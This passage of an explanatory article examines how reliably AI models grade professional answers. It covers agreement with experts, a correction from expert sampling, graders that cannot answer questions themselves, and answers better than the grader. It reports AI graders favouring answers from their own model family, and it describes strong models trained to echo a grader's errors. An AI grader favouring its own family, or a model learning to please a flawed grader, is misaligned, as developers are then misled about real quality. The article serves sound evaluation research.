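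The low figure for rubrics is unsurprising, because the lawyers' own rubric scores hardly recovered the intended order. But pooling the lawyers' comparisons recovered it almost perfectly, and pooling GPT-5.4's choices should have done the same if its errors had been independent. The model may instead have kept choosing the weaker level on certain tasks, in which case further gradings would only have repeated the mistake. This explanation is tentative because the preliminary checks and the main grading used different prompts.

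GPT-5.4-mini matched the lawyers' comparisons better than the larger GPT-5.4, at 0.611. The difference may be due to chance, since there were only 30 tasks and three levels, but developers can't assume that the more capable model will be the better grader. GPT-5.4 and the lawyers also used penalties differently. When Yang and colleagues removed the penalties from the rubric scores, GPT-5.4 recovered the intended order much better, while the lawyers' results hardly changed.

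AI graders can also repeat the experts' mistakes. Developers train models partly on human ratings, so the models may learn to reward length or agreeable advice as people do. Measuring graders by their agreement with experts can even penalise one that avoids a shared error. Suppose the profession's prevailing view is right on 80% of questions, and each expert follows it 90% of the time:

| Grader | Agreement with an expert | Correct |
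|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 82% | 74% |
| AI grader that always follows the prevailing view | 90% | 80% |
| AI grader that is always right | 74% | 100% |

Graders are usually tested on how well they agree with experts, so a grader that repeats the experts' errors would pass while a perfect one would fail. To tell the two apart, researchers need some answers whose errors they know without relying on expert grades, such as replies with planted mistakes.

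### Favouring relatives

AI graders often favour their own answers, and may also favour those of other models from the same developer. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5-based grader agreed less well with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, which they link to earlier research on self-preference. Agreement was closer to the experts' level for models from other companies, including Claude Opus 4.1, so the difficulty of grading strong work doesn't fully explain the gap. But the grader could have agreed less with experts because it was too harsh on OpenAI's models rather than too lenient. Comparing the win rates that experts and the AI grader give each model would show which it was.

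A model family can also influence a benchmark before any grading starts. In *LexRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had legal experts write criteria for open-ended questions about Chinese law. They tested the criteria on a large, medium and small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They flagged a question for repair if a larger model scored lower than a smaller one or if all three scored alike, and dropped it if it still failed to separate the models. Of 872 questions, 649 remained.

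Another Qwen model then graded 18 models, several of them also from the Qwen family. The grader checked only narrow criteria, which left little room for favouritism, and legal experts approved every revision. Still, the filter could have removed questions on which a larger Qwen model really does give worse advice. Using a grader and test models from unrelated developers would reduce both risks.

Developers don't have to choose between experts and AI graders. An AI model can grade every answer while experts grade a random sample, which then serves to correct the AI's average:

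$$\text{corrected mean} = \text{AI mean on all answers} + \text{mean of (expert} - \text{AI) on the sample}$$

If the AI grader gives 20,000 replies an average of 4.2, and experts score a sample of 200 of them an average of 0.3 points lower than the AI did, the corrected mean is 3.9. How much work this saves depends on how closely the AI's scores track the experts'. If the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the differences between expert and AI scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 200 expert grades give as precise a mean as about 310 would without the AI. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, they give as precise a mean as about 1,250 would. Developers should estimate the correction separately for each chatbot, because a grader that favours chatbots from its own model family will need a larger correction for them. The method does not remove any bias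 that the experts share.

### Graders that don't know the answer

In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick and colleagues tested AI graders on 1,200 AI answers that people had marked as correct or incorrect. The graders could agree well with people overall and still do badly at grading answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. Giving them a correct answer written by a person helped a great deal. A weak model with a good reference answer matched people's grades better than a stronger model with one written by AI.

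This problem doesn't show in the overall figure when the grader can answer most of the questions. Developers most need reliable grades on the questions it can't answer, because the chatbot is more likely to be wrong on those too. If the chatbot and the grader learned the same mistake, the grader will mark the error as correct.

Having a reference answer does not always make an AI model a reliable grader. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had AI models take the written exam for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o was given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it scored every piece of work higher than the examining committee did. The scores were similar for style and language but far apart on legal substance, where GPT-4o overlooked many of the weaknesses the committee found.

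The two results are compatible. A reference answer gives a grader the expected conclusion, which is often enough to mark a factual answer right or wrong. To grade legal reasoning, the grader must also detect when an argument reaches the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be much better at this, but developers should test them on substance separately from style.

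### Answers that are better than the grader

Experts face the same difficulty when an AI model knows more than they do. A physician who has never heard of a rare drug interaction may mark down a reply that correctly warns about it. As models improve, such mistakes make up more of the rejected answers. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers and catches 90% of incorrect ones:

| Answers that are really correct | Answers rejected | Rejections that are the grader's mistake |
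|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 8% |
| 90% | 14% | 33% |
| 97% | 8% | 64% |
| 99% | 6% | 85% |

The grader is equally careful in every row. A developer can treat nearly every rejection of a weak model's answers as a fault to fix, but training a very strong model to avoid rejections would mostly teach it to repeat the grader's errors.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of 100 questions from PHYBench, which automatically compares a model's formula with a reference formula. The model's answers to 56 questions were still marked wrong after up to five attempts. According to the audit, the grader had rejected equivalent answers in 40 of these cases, the benchmark contained errors in 13, and the model was at fault in three. After corrections, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 26.5% to 90.2%.

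Most of those mistakes came from a program that couldn't recognise the same formula written another way, and an expert panel would probably avoid them. The 13 benchmark errors are closer to the problem with grading professional advice, because the standard was wrong. Physicists can discover such an error by working through the problem again, but a lawyer who doubts a memo's strategy has no equivalent calculation.

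In GDPval, experts agreed less about the work of stronger models. That work may have been closer in quality to the human professionals' work, making the choice harder, or some graders may have missed its advantages. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and it may not fall at all if all the graders lack the same knowledge. OpenAI's second review of GPT-5's losses is more informative because other experts sometimes preferred the model's work, which makes at least some of those losses doubtful.

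Developers can apply the same idea to advice by asking graders to name the fault behind each low score. A specialist can then check the fault against a drug reference or statute. If the fault doesn't exist, the grade should change. Asking the AI model to defend its answer is riskier, because a persuasive defence could convince a grader even if the answer is wrong.

The specialist should also check a random sample of the accepted answers, because checking only the rejected ones would bias the result upwards. If the second check overturns 30 of 100 rejections but only two of 100 acceptances, the panel is mostly failing to recognise good answers. If it overturns similar numbers of both, the panel may be careless. Some advice, such as a negotiating strategy, can't be settled by any reference, so developers may have to track what happens to the people who follow it.
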